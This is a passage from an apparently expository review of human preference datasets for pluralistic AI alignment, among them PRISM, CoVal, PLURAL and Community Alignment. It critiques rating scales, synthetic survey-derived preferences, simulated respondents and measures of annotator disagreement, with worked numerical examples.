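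Analysts can also subtract each person's average without dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps differences in spread, or use only the order of the scores. Analysts need raw scores, despite their flaws, to study whether a group is satisfied, but order is usually enough to study which answer the group prefers.

Kirk and colleagues ranked models mostly by order, counting wins in pairwise comparisons. They set a five-point threshold for ties so that a trivial difference in slider position wouldn't count as a preference. The threshold affects people differently depending on how widely they space their scores. If someone scores answers A, B and C at 84, 80 and 76, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. Tom's scores, which are 20 points apart, produce no ties. The experiment in which small groups picked a model for everyone used both mean rating, which depends on how people use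 the slider, and mean choice, which depends only on which model each person put first.

### Turning ratings into labels

*DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treated ratings of 80 or more as high preferences and ratings of 60 or less as low preferences. It applied these cut-offs to PRISM's survey ratings of how much qualities such as factuality and creativity matter, not to PRISM's ratings of answers.

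GPT-4o turned these ratings into descriptions of what each person wanted. It then wrote questions, each with one answer that fitted the description and one that deliberately didn't. The researchers removed 258 poor examples and used the remaining 23,763 questions to test and train models.

Under this scheme, someone who never moves the slider past 75 has no high preferences, even if they rate factuality far above everything else. Someone who rates everything between 85 and 100 has only high preferences, even if they care much more about some qualities than others. Labelling each person's highest and lowest ratings would preserve these differences, but it would also show differences for people who care about everything equally.

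Liang and colleagues describe the thresholds as cut-offs for building contrasting examples and don't claim that they measure how strongly people hold a value. They also had people check 6,406 of the examples, and when these reviewers preferred one answer, it was the intended one 97% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o followed the labels. But the reviewers worked from the same profiles and ratings, so they couldn't tell whether a low rating reflected a person's priorities or cautious use of the slider.

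Such an error would also recur across many questions, because each participant completed the survey once but the benchmark has an average of 17 questions per participant. Liang and colleagues report that models satisfied the preferences of users born in Brazil in only 5.6–27.8% of cases, compared with 83–95% for Portugal. The Brazilian figures equal 1/18 and 5/18, and six conversations with three questions each would yield 18 questions, so the result for Brazil may rest on one participant's sliders. Liang and colleagues warn against treating country results as population estimates.

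Cut-offs can also create opposing groups where none exist. In the PRISM survey, answers on whether a model should reflect the user's values were nearly normally distributed, with a mean of 54 and a standard deviation of 26, so most people were in the middle. DiverValue-Bench leaves this question out, but its cut-offs would classify about 16% of people as high and 59% as low. Two people who answered 60 and 80 would be placed in opposite groups, though their answers are less than one standard deviation apart.

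### What people say matters

PRISM's participants rated how well their favourite model had performed on each of a list of qualities, such as whether its answer was well written, and how much each quality had mattered in their choice. These two sets of ratings correlated strongly with each other, except for safety, and only weakly with the survey answers. The exception makes sense, because an answer can be safe without safety being the reason anyone chose it. The strong correlations may be partly an artefact of rating the same qualities twice in a row, since someone who had just praised an answer's writing might well give writing as a reason for choosing it.

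The weak correlation between the survey answers and the later ratings may also be partly statistical. Ratings after a conversation clustered near 100 because people were rating the model they had liked best, and such a narrow range tends to weaken correlations. For example, if the correlation would be 0.5 when people rated models of every quality, it would fall to about 0.28 in a sample of conversations whose ratings varied half as much.

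People's priorities may also change with the situation. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed general questionnaires about their values and said which values should come first in concrete situations, such as a family conflict. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these specific priorities, which could reverse from one topic to another. This could explain the weak link found in PRISM even if people accurately reported what they want. Someone may want creativity in a birthday poem but not in an answer to a tax question, and the survey collected only one rating of how important creativity is to them.

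### Asking for reasons

Even a perfect record of preferences may not reveal the reasons behind them. Two people may both rank a balanced answer on universal basic income first, one because she thinks a chatbot shouldn't take sides and the other because the answer cites the most evidence. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should ask for value priorities directly, since people with different priorities can arrive at similar answers. In their data, people's stated priorities were consistent with their responses. This is encouraging, though people who state a priority before responding may want the two to match.

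After each conversation in PRISM, participants described in free text what was good, bad or missing, using 29 words on average. Such comments can raise points no researcher thought to ask about, but it is hard to count how many people share a concern. If 20 people praise an answer's sources and 80 don't mention them, some of the 80 may care about sources just as much.

CoVal combines free text with ratings. Hitzig and colleagues describe a procedure with several steps:

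1. A language model generated different points of view on the ideal answer to a contested prompt. A model then wrote answers that simulated those viewpoints, and the researchers picked four at random.
2. Participants ranked the four answers.
3. They saw six ready-made criteria for a good answer and rated each from −10 to +10. A positive number meant that the model should do it, a negative number that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared.
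4. They could add criteria of their own and rate those too. No other participant saw these additions.
5. Language models helped remove unusable criteria, such as "+1" or a demand to be neutral and also take a side. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

Because the ratings came after the ranking, some participants may have looked for criteria that justified a choice they had already made. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may also have influenced what people thought to add.

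The full version of the dataset keeps all of these criteria, about 15 per prompt. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, then participants wrote at least nine of the 15, each rated only by the person who wrote it. The full version is therefore good at showing the range of things people want, but for most of the criteria it can't show how many people want them.

To make the core version, the researchers used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something to do, merge duplicates and choose up to four that had high average ratings and didn't conflict. About 95% of prompts had four criteria in this version.

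### From criteria to a score

Hitzig and colleagues use the criteria to score new answers. In the full version, an answer's score is

$$S = \frac{1}{S_{\max}} \sum_{k \,\in\, \text{satisfied}} \bar{r}_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

where $\bar{r}_k$ is the average rating of criterion *k*, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $S_{\max}$ is the highest total an answer could achieve. The sum covers only the criteria that the answer satisfies.

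Suppose a prompt has three criteria. Sixteen people rate "cites evidence" +6 on average. This average is multiplied by the fourth root of the number of raters, which is 2, so the criterion is worth 12 points. The same people rate "takes a side" −2 on average, so it is worth −4. One participant adds "discusses the effect on work" and is the only person to rate it, at +10, so it is worth 10. The highest possible total is 22. An answer that cites evidence and takes a side, but doesn't discuss the effect on work, earns 8 of the 22 points, or 36%.

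In this example, one participant's own criterion counts almost as much as one that 16 people rated, because the fourth root gives the ratings of 16 people only twice the weight of one person's. This protects unusual concerns, but it also rewards anyone who writes a criterion and gives it a 10.

The average hides disagreement about a criterion. If eight people rate "takes a side" +10 and eight rate it −10, its average is zero and it adds nothing to the score, just as if nobody cared about it. As with PRISM's slider, people who favour extreme numbers also have more influence than people who rarely go beyond 3.

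The simpler core score is the share of the criteria that an answer satisfies. It avoids the full version's problem of contradictory demands but loses much of the disagreement. For the prompt about polygyny in Senegal, the full version has positive ratings both for including relevant Islamic context and for avoiding moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and the core version drops both criteria.

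The remaining criteria can be controversial even if they don't conflict with one another. One user wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria for this prompt, the model should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents would reject that. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

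The criteria make differences between models easier to understand. On the same prompt, GPT-5-Thinking met all four core criteria and GPT-5-Chat met two. The chat model neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor supplied a short script for the conversation. A reader who thinks a model shouldn't urge parents to express unconditional love can remove that criterion and check whether the ranking changes, which they couldn't do with rankings alone.

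### Testing the criteria

Hitzig and colleagues' test included 982 new and returning participants and 140 of the prompts. Each prompt had three answers: the original crowd's favourite, a rewrite incorporating some of the criteria, and a rewrite aimed only at general helpfulness and clarity. Both versions of the score predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time. But when the researchers combined everyone's rankings into one order per prompt, the full version matched 75% of the pairwise comparisons in that order and the core version matched 76%.

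The second measure is higher because combining rankings removes individual disagreement. If people split 60 to 40 on every pair, a score that always matches the majority's choice will reproduce the combined order perfectly and still be wrong about 40% of individual choices. The 75–76% therefore shows that the criteria predict the crowd's overall preferences fairly well, not that they suit three-quarters of people.

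The test also covered a narrow range of answers. All three were the crowd's favourite or rewrites of it, so none started from a viewpoint that only a minority liked. The original four answers were written to represent different viewpoints, which makes them a closer match to the problem of contested values. The full version ordered 61% of pairs of those answers as the crowd did, and the core version 58%, even though the same people had supplied both the criteria and the rankings.

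Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of results are hard to compare because the answers differed. The lower figures for the original answers are still surprising, because those answers had a wider range of scores and, in the new test, predictions were more accurate when scores were further apart. One possible explanation is that criteria averaged over a crowd work better for choosing among versions of a popular answer than among answers that express different values.

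### How the format affects trained models

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested whether the way researchers record judgements changes the models that developers train. In their study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five answers to prompts about gender. Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to judge whether each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, or stereotypically biased.

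An uncensored model wrote the answers. According to the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values* (2025), the researchers gave it different instructions, such as to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or with a focus on equality. About three people rated each answer.

Separate ratings captured mixed judgements that one overall verdict would have missed. Of the answers participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 21% as toxic and 34% as stereotypically biased.

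Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. The kind of regression they used normally gives changes in the odds of a higher rating. If these percentages are changes in odds, and half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree.

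Some of these differences could come from how groups use the scale, since a group that tends to agree with statements will give higher ratings. But Black participants gave significantly higher ratings only for emotional awareness and sensitivity, not for helpfulness or toxicity. A general tendency to agree would probably have raised all four ratings.

The researchers then trained seven models on ratings from different groups and had GPT-4o-mini score the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but it applied the same standard to every model. The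 lower score for models trained on Black participants' ratings may therefore mean only that those participants judge emotional awareness by a different standard.

Ali and colleagues tested the effect of the rating scale by converting the same five-point ratings into three-point and two-point versions. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The difference between five points and two is about as large as the differences between demographic groups. Nobody answered on the shorter scales, so the experiment measures the effect of discarding detail afterwards, and people given only two options might think about them differently. The two-point version also had less data because it dropped every neutral rating.

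The researchers also compared five ways of handling disagreement between people who rated the same answer:

| Method | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But differences in the amount of data explain some of the pattern. People agreed completely on only about 15% of the answers, so keeping only those answers left little to train on. Keeping every rating supplied 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 answers, while majority voting gave each answer at most one.

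Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, even though it too leaves each answer with a single rating. An average doesn't show who disagreed, but unlike a majority vote, it changes when a dissenter gives a stronger rating. The experiment is therefore better evidence for recording how strongly people judge an answer than for keeping minority views separate.

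## Preference data written from value surveys

Ratings, rankings and written reasons depend on finding people to judge a model's answers, which is hard in much of the world. Agarwal and colleagues count nine PRISM participants from India, one from Brazil and none from Zimbabwe. To cover countries like these, they built PLURAL from survey interviews that social scientists had already conducted with nationally representative samples. They used language models to write the preference data from the answers.

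### Survey questions as a test for models

Researchers first used opinion surveys to test language models rather than to train them. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had asked Americans. They put the questions to nine models and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. They then compared these probabilities with the answers of the US population and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats and people over 65. For one question with *N* possible answers, the score is

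$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

where *W* is the average number of steps along the answer scale that separate the two sets of answers. Suppose everyone picks "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks "a fair amount", one step away, scores 0.67, and a model that always picks "not at all" scores 0.

On most topics, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Training on human feedback seemed to widen this gap. It also shifted the models' answers towards those of liberal, educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues call their dataset a probe and warn developers against simply maximising the score, since matching a group's opinions isn't always desirable.

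*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. An Anthropic model's answers were most like those of people in the US, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave a strong economy a probability of about 1%, although 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it.

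Later work cast doubt on such comparisons. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from a US Census Bureau survey and found that the models favoured answers labelled A. When the researchers shuffled the answers to remove this bias, the models' choices became close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group splits most evenly across the options, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

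More capable models also gave unstable answers. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions from GlobalOpinionQA. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *GYROval* (2026) lists one study that found stronger cultural patterns when models could answer freely, and another that found little change.

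Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, showed how much the method of generating a model's answers can affect how closely they appear to match people's. He measured the squared difference between average answers, which is 0.009 between the US and the UK and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When a small Mistral model reasoned before answering and he sampled its answers repeatedly, the difference from the American average was 0.022. When the model always picked the most likely next word, the difference was 0.188. Even in the closer version, the model's answers to different questions weren't linked in the way people's are. For example, people who want a larger role for religion in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. The pattern of such links in the model's answers differed more from the American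 pattern than the patterns of any two countries he studied differed from each other.

PLURAL avoids these problems in its source data because people gave the survey answers. But developers can't easily train a chatbot on multiple-choice answers. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues found in *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) that training on World Values Survey data alone can make a model's representations of different cultures more alike and interfere with its factual knowledge. Adding text from Wikipedia and stories about social norms made these representations more distinct. This is a reason to turn survey answers into realistic situations, as Agarwal and colleagues did.

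### From a survey answer to a pair of replies

The Integrated Values Survey combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart. In the 2017–2022 round, trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. They worked face to face and in widely spoken languages, so they could include people who can't read English or don't own a computer.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing. They dropped questions about the state of the world, such as whether elections are fair, and about personal practice, such as how often people attend religious services. Dropping these makes sense if the aim is to isolate values, but religious attendance might predict quite well whether a grieving user wants a religious reply.

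They then selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. A sample of 100 can have the right demographic mix and still give imprecise estimates. If half of a country's people hold a view, the margin of error for that share is about 10 percentage points.

One published example comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties with a lower secondary education. It appears to use a survey question on whether people have joined an unofficial strike, might do so or never would. The example doesn't include her answer, but the result suggests that she never would. The pipeline has two stages:

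1. A language model receives her demographic profile, the survey question and her answer. It invents a realistic request for advice, a short preferred reply that fits her answer and a short dispreferred reply that contradicts it. Here, a factory worker's colleagues are planning an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the worker is afraid of losing their job.
2. A model expands each reply into a full, persuasive answer. The preferred one tells the worker not to strike and to report the dangers through official channels. The dispreferred one argues that there is strength in numbers and suggests checking whether the law protects workers who protest.

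The preferred answer refers to "the position you've shared", although the worker hasn't shared one. The phrase probably came from the second stage's instructions, which tell the model to maintain a given position.

For each respondent and question group, the first stage produces five triplets, each made up of a prompt and two replies. The researchers randomly chose among models from OpenAI, Mistral and DeepSeek to vary the style, and all the text is in English. With 2,000 respondents and 41 question groups, this comes to 410,000 triplets, fewer than the roughly 500,000 that Agarwal and colleagues report. Their training sets of 17,400 to 18,884 triplets per country also fit the lower figure better. Either way, each country's data depends on the survey answers of 100 people, and generating more scenarios from those answers would not show what anyone else thinks.

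### Three validations

Agarwal and colleagues first checked whether the synthetic data preserves differences between people in five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. For each respondent, they converted the preferred and dispreferred replies into numbers that represent the replies' meaning, subtracted the dispreferred numbers from the preferred ones and averaged the differences. A simple classifier identified a respondent's country from this average 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% by chance.

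This shows that PLURAL contains information about countries, but not that all of it came from the survey. The model that wrote the replies was given each respondent's country. Subtracting one reply from the other removes details that appear in both, such as place names, but it would not remove a stereotype that affects only the preferred reply, such as an appeal to harmony whenever the respondent is Japanese. Generating replies from the same survey answers with the country hidden or changed could test for this.

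A check of diversity within countries compared how far apart each country's respondents were before and after the conversion. The two distributions of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance. But this comparison doesn't check whether the same people remain far apart. Two Brazilians who agreed in the survey could end up with opposing replies while two others moved closer together, and the distributions could still match. In a manual check of 50 triplets, 98% fitted the respondent's answers. A few had implausible details, such as a cannabis shop in Japan.

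For the second validation, the researchers trained a separate version of a small Llama model on each country's data. They gave each version 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward the best performers, and GPT-5 Mini scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions. They compared these scores with results from GLOBE, a study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. Training moved each of the five versions closer to its country's GLOBE profile, reducing the average error by 15.7% (Japan) to 27.7% (India).

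The 27.7% improvement is relative to the same Llama model before training, although the paper's abstract describes it as an improvement on strong baselines. A fairer test of the survey's contribution compared two sets of 5,000 synthetic examples for India. Examples written from survey answers reduced the error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for examples written from invented personas. This is good evidence that the real answers add something beyond what a model can make up about India.

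The trained models were still far from their targets. On a 1-to-7 scale, the Indian model's average error fell from 1.304 to 0.943, but the five countries' real profiles differ from one another by only 0.494 on average. Part of the error may come from comparing an AI judge's scores with managers' survey answers. The trained models also differed from one another by only 0.089, about 18% of the difference between the real profiles. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a shift shared by all five models. Checking whether the Indian model fits India better than the Japanese model does would help separate this shift from what each model learned about its own country.

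In the third validation, 176 people recruited through Prolific saw pairs of answers from different models and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. Against the untrained Llama, the estimated chance of choosing the PLURAL-trained model was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Against a model trained on Community Alignment, the estimate was 62% in India and 52% in Brazil.

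Agarwal and colleagues chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so these figures probably overstate how often people would notice a difference in ordinary use. More importantly, a person can find an answer typical of her country without wanting it herself. One Japanese evaluator described the country's values as centred on harmony but personally cared more about individual expression. A model that reproduced a familiar stereotype might therefore do well on this test. The researchers also asked which answer fitted people's own values, but did not report the results because they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values. Those results would still be useful as the study's only direct evidence of what people prefer.

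### From an attitude to a preference about a reply

No survey respondent judged the replies in PLURAL, so its preference labels are inferred from survey answers. The Brazilian woman presumably said that she would never join an unofficial strike, and the pipeline labels her as preferring a chatbot that advises her or others against joining one. But she might prefer to hear both sides, or might value the information about legal protection in the dispreferred reply. Similarly, someone who tells an interviewer that bribery is sometimes justifiable may not want a chatbot that recommends it.

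Some evidence suggests that surveys measure people's values reasonably well. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values without knowing the sources. One chart came from a standard questionnaire and the other from a model that had analysed their conversations with a chatbot. Participants judged the questionnaire's chart more accurate 75% of the time.

Inferring what people prefer in concrete cases from their answers to general questions is less reliable. *LKValues* (2026) describes a pilot in Sri Lanka in which many people rated "political freedom" as not very important when asked directly but supported it more strongly when it came up in a scenario. The researchers suspect that the term was unfamiliar. A pipeline like PLURAL's would rely on the direct answers and write replies that play down political freedom. In PRISM, too, what people said they wanted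 correlated weakly with what they said had mattered in their choices.

Inferring people's chatbot preferences from their survey answers can exaggerate differences between countries, even when the inference is moderately accurate. Suppose 80% of people in country A and 40% in country B say they would never join an unofficial strike. In both countries, 70% of those people want a chatbot to advise against joining one, as do 40% of everyone else. The share who want this advice is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64% in A and, by the same calculation, 52% in B. Preference data written from the survey would record 80% and 40%, a gap of 40 points instead of 12.

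The pipeline also discards uncertainty. Its instructions tell the model to take sides, so even a lukewarm survey answer produces a strong argument for one position. The pipeline cannot record that someone finds both replies acceptable or would reject both.

Researchers could test the inference directly by asking people the survey questions, generating replies from their answers, and having the same people choose between the replies. Zhang and colleagues have shown that nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in five countries can judge replies.

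### Simulated respondents

Some researchers also leave out the human answers and instruct a model to respond to a survey as a particular person would. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model may exaggerate differences between groups, showing contrasts that real respondents don't. PLURAL doesn't simulate survey answers this way, but its models fill in each scenario from a respondent's demographic profile, so similar errors could enter its data.

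GlobalOpinionQA provided an early example of such a caricature. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74%, although only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. Models can also understate the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models portrayed different countries very similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every scale.

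Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured both errors. They calculated how far each country's answers lie from the average of all countries, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions called Jensen-Shannon divergence. They then divided the simulated result by the human one:

$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\text{average divergence among simulated respondents}}{\text{average divergence among people}}$$

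A score of 100% means that the simulation has the right amount of variation between countries. The researchers used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a personality test in three. They simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four models:

| What the model was told | CDP |
|---|---|
| To answer as an average person from the country | 184–501% |
| A short invented persona, expanded into a character profile | 44–99% |
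| A detailed persona, including religion, politics and income | 14–59% |

These percentages make the errors look larger than they are, because the measure grows roughly with the square of the gap. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another say yes. A simulation that doubles the gap, to 90% and 10%, has a CDP of 484%, while one that halves it, to 60% and 40%, has a CDP of 24%. By this rule of thumb, the detailed personas preserved roughly 37–77% of the real gaps.

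Both errors also come partly from the instructions. Three hundred simulated respondents who all play the average Indian will tend to give the same answer, which makes the countries look more different. The detailed personas were given religion, politics and other traits from the same list for every country, which makes the countries look more alike, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment is therefore better evidence against these ways of simulating people than against simulation in general.

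The detailed personas usually came closest to each country's real answers, even though they were the worst at preserving differences between countries, because those differences are small compared with the models' other errors. On the World Values Survey questions, giving every country the same average answers would produce an error only about 9% as large as a typical simulation's. Similarly, a model can improve on PLURAL's automated test by moving closer to a country's profile without becoming much more distinct from models trained for other countries.

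### Where annotators are hard to find

The case for PLURAL is strongest in countries where developers would otherwise have no data. Prolific didn't have enough participants in Malaysia or Zimbabwe even for the small human evaluation. Without survey-derived data, a developer who wanted to serve Zimbabweans would have to rely on a model's existing assumptions about them. The comparison for India suggests that real survey answers improve on those assumptions. The same pipeline could cover all 92 countries at a fraction of the cost of recruiting annotators in each.

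Nobody has checked PLURAL's replies with people in the countries that need it most. A local survey team could, for example, ask 50 Zimbabweans to answer the survey questions and then each judge ten pairs of replies written from their own answers. The 500 choices would give a first estimate of how often the pipeline picks the reply that a person wants.

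## Calculating how much people disagree

PLURAL infers what each survey respondent would prefer. The other main datasets record judgements people actually made, so researchers can calculate how often those people disagree. Several statistics do this, and they can give different impressions of the same judgements.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose four people read four answers to a prompt about grief and mark each answer as acceptable (1) or not (0):

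| | A | B | C | D | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of people who gave an answer the same mark. Four people form six pairs, and all six agree on both A and D. On B, only two pairs agree (Ana with Ben, and Chloe with Dev), so agreement is 2/6, or 33%. It is also 33% on C. The average over the four answers is 67%.

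Entropy measures how evenly people spread across the options:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of people who chose option *k*. It is 0 when everyone gives the same mark and 1 bit when two marks split people evenly. Here it is 0 for A and D and 1 for B and C, an average of 0.5. If people pick one of four answers, entropy can rise to 2 bits. The formula ignores any order among the options, so a split between "terrible" and "perfect" counts the same as a split between "good" and "very good".

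Agreement of 67% sounds high, but people who marked half the answers acceptable at random would agree 50% of the time. A chance-corrected coefficient allows for this. One of the best known is Fleiss's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each mark's overall share and adding up the results. Eight of the 16 marks are 1, so $P_e$ is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and κ is (0.67 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.33. People are a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

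Correcting for chance agreement has a large effect when one label dominates. If each rater calls 95% of answers safe, chance agreement is 90.5%, and observed agreement of 91% gives a κ of only 0.05. A low κ may therefore occur because the answers hardly varied, even if raters rarely disagreed.

A fourth approach divides the variance of the marks into parts:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

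Here μ is the average of all the marks, $a_i$ is how far person *i*'s own average lies from it, $b_j$ is how far answer *j*'s average lies from it, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever remains. Squaring each part and adding up over the 16 marks gives:

| Part | Sum of squares | Share | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item ($b$) | 2.0 | 50% | Some answers are more widely accepted |
| Person ($a$) | 0.5 | 12.5% | Some people accept more answers |
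| Person-by-item ($c$) | 1.5 | 37.5% | Particular people like particular answers |

These shares describe only the 16 marks. To estimate the shares in a wider population, an analyst would subtract the amount that random variation adds to each part. Here, that would reduce the person part to zero.

Now suppose that Ana and Dev swap their marks for answer C. Each answer still has the same number of supporters, so pairwise agreement, entropy and kappa don't change. But everyone now accepts exactly two answers (A and B for Ana and Ben, A and C for Chloe and Dev), so the person part falls to zero and the person-by-item part rises to 50%. A developer choosing between B and C cares about the person-by-item part, because someone who is generous to every answer doesn't favour one over another.

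### Why overlap is not enough

When each person marks each answer only once, the person-by-item part also contains carelessness and indecision. More people won't remove this ambiguity. A 60/40 split between answers A and B can come from a population where everyone picks A 60% of the time, or from one where 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B. The chance that two different people agree is the same in both:

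$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$$

Even if a million people each judged this pair once, the two populations would look identical. Only repeat judgments from the same people can distinguish them. People in the first population repeat their choice 52% of the time, while people in the second always do.

The same reasoning covers the cases in between. Let $p_i$ be person *i*'s chance of picking A, with an average of μ and a variance of *V* across people. Then

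$$\text{agreement between two people} = \mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2$$

$$\text{agreement of one person with herself} = \mu^2 + (1-\mu)^2 + 2V$$

so *V* is half the gap between the two. In the second population it is (1 − 0.52)/2 = 0.24, the most that a 60/40 split allows. If people repeated themselves 76% of the time, *V* would be 0.12, and stable differences between people would account for half the variance in their choices. This assumes that people don't simply remember what they chose before.

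Asking people about related prompts can partly replace asking them about the same prompt twice. Suppose 60% of people choose a religious reply to a prompt about grief, and 60% do so for a prompt about illness. If everyone has the same 60% chance of choosing the religious reply each time, a person's choice on one prompt doesn't predict their choice on the other, and the two choices match 52% of the time. If the same 60% of people choose the religious reply both times, each person's choices always match. A match rate well above 52% would therefore reveal stable differences between people. A rate of 52% wouldn't rule them out, though, because a person's views on the two prompts can be firm but unrelated.

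Statistical assumptions can also substitute for repeats, at some risk. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on the assumption that preferences vary in strength. Standard direct preference optimisation uses one fixed number for how sharply people distinguish between answers. MixDPO instead draws this number from a distribution, whose shape it learns from pairwise choices. Those choices don't show how strong each preference is, so the estimated spread depends on the assumed family of distributions and on the quality differences the model has learned.

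Imai and colleagues also use Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data as a relatively homogeneous comparison, because it has no demographic labels. But missing labels are not evidence of agreement, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their workers only about 63% of the time. MixDPO may still be a better way to train a model, but its estimates are weak evidence of how much people differ.

### What each dataset can identify

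In PRISM, only one person judged each prompt, so none of the four measures works for a single item. Clusters of near-identical prompts help only a little. The seven religious and seven irreligious people who asked whether God exists form 91 pairs. If each person saw four of the 21 models at random, each pair of people would have an average of 0.17 comparisons of the same two models in common. The whole cluster would have about 16 shared comparisons, only about eight of them between a religious and an irreligious person. Even in those, the two people may have read differently worded answers.

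PRISM is more useful for finding patterns in one person's preferences, since most participants held about six conversations. An analyst could check whether someone who prefers a blunt answer about immigration also prefers one about religion, although the comparison would be less precise because the answers to choose from differed.

In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. If ten people's votes for the four answers are 5, 3, 1 and 1, 13 of the 45 possible pairs of people agree, or 29%, compared with 25% on average if everyone picked at random. Because each person picks exactly one answer per prompt, the person part of the variance is always zero, leaving only the item and person-by-item parts.

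Ten votes are too few to measure disagreement on a single prompt reliably. If annotators picked at random among the four answers, some answer would still get at least five of the ten votes on about 31% of prompts. An average over all 2,582 prompts is much more precise. Pairwise agreement is safer than entropy for comparing prompts with different numbers of annotators, because entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. With ten people picking at random among four answers, the estimate averages about 1.8 bits, while the true value is 2.

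Overlap is more informative when the same people judge many shared prompts. Community Alignment has 62,295 conversations that open with a preset prompt, or about 17 per annotator, so researchers can check whether people who agree on one prompt also agree on others. Zhang and colleagues do not report having annotators judge the same answers twice, so patterns across prompts are the best available evidence of stable differences between annotators.

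Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset with this kind of overlap. They mention one predecessor, DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety, 2023), in which several people judged each conversation. Kirk and colleagues report that it also records the raters' demographics. Researchers can therefore use DICES to check whether people disagree about the same conversation and whether their judgments differ by demographic group. But its raters judged safety, and two people can agree that an answer is safe while disagreeing about whether they want it.

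CoVal also has overlap, with roughly 17 people for each prompt. Its prompts cover contested topics, while Community Alignment's preset prompts mostly avoid politics, so CoVal is better for studying disagreement about controversial questions. HUMAINE (Petrova et al.) has no overlap because participants wrote their own messages. Returning participants also received new pairs of models, which ruled out repeated judgements.

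### A chance baseline for the five-country survey

The missing repeats matter for one of the main claims about human diversity. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people and concluded that preferences vary widely because people's value scores, despite having a single peak near the middle, spread well into all four quadrants.

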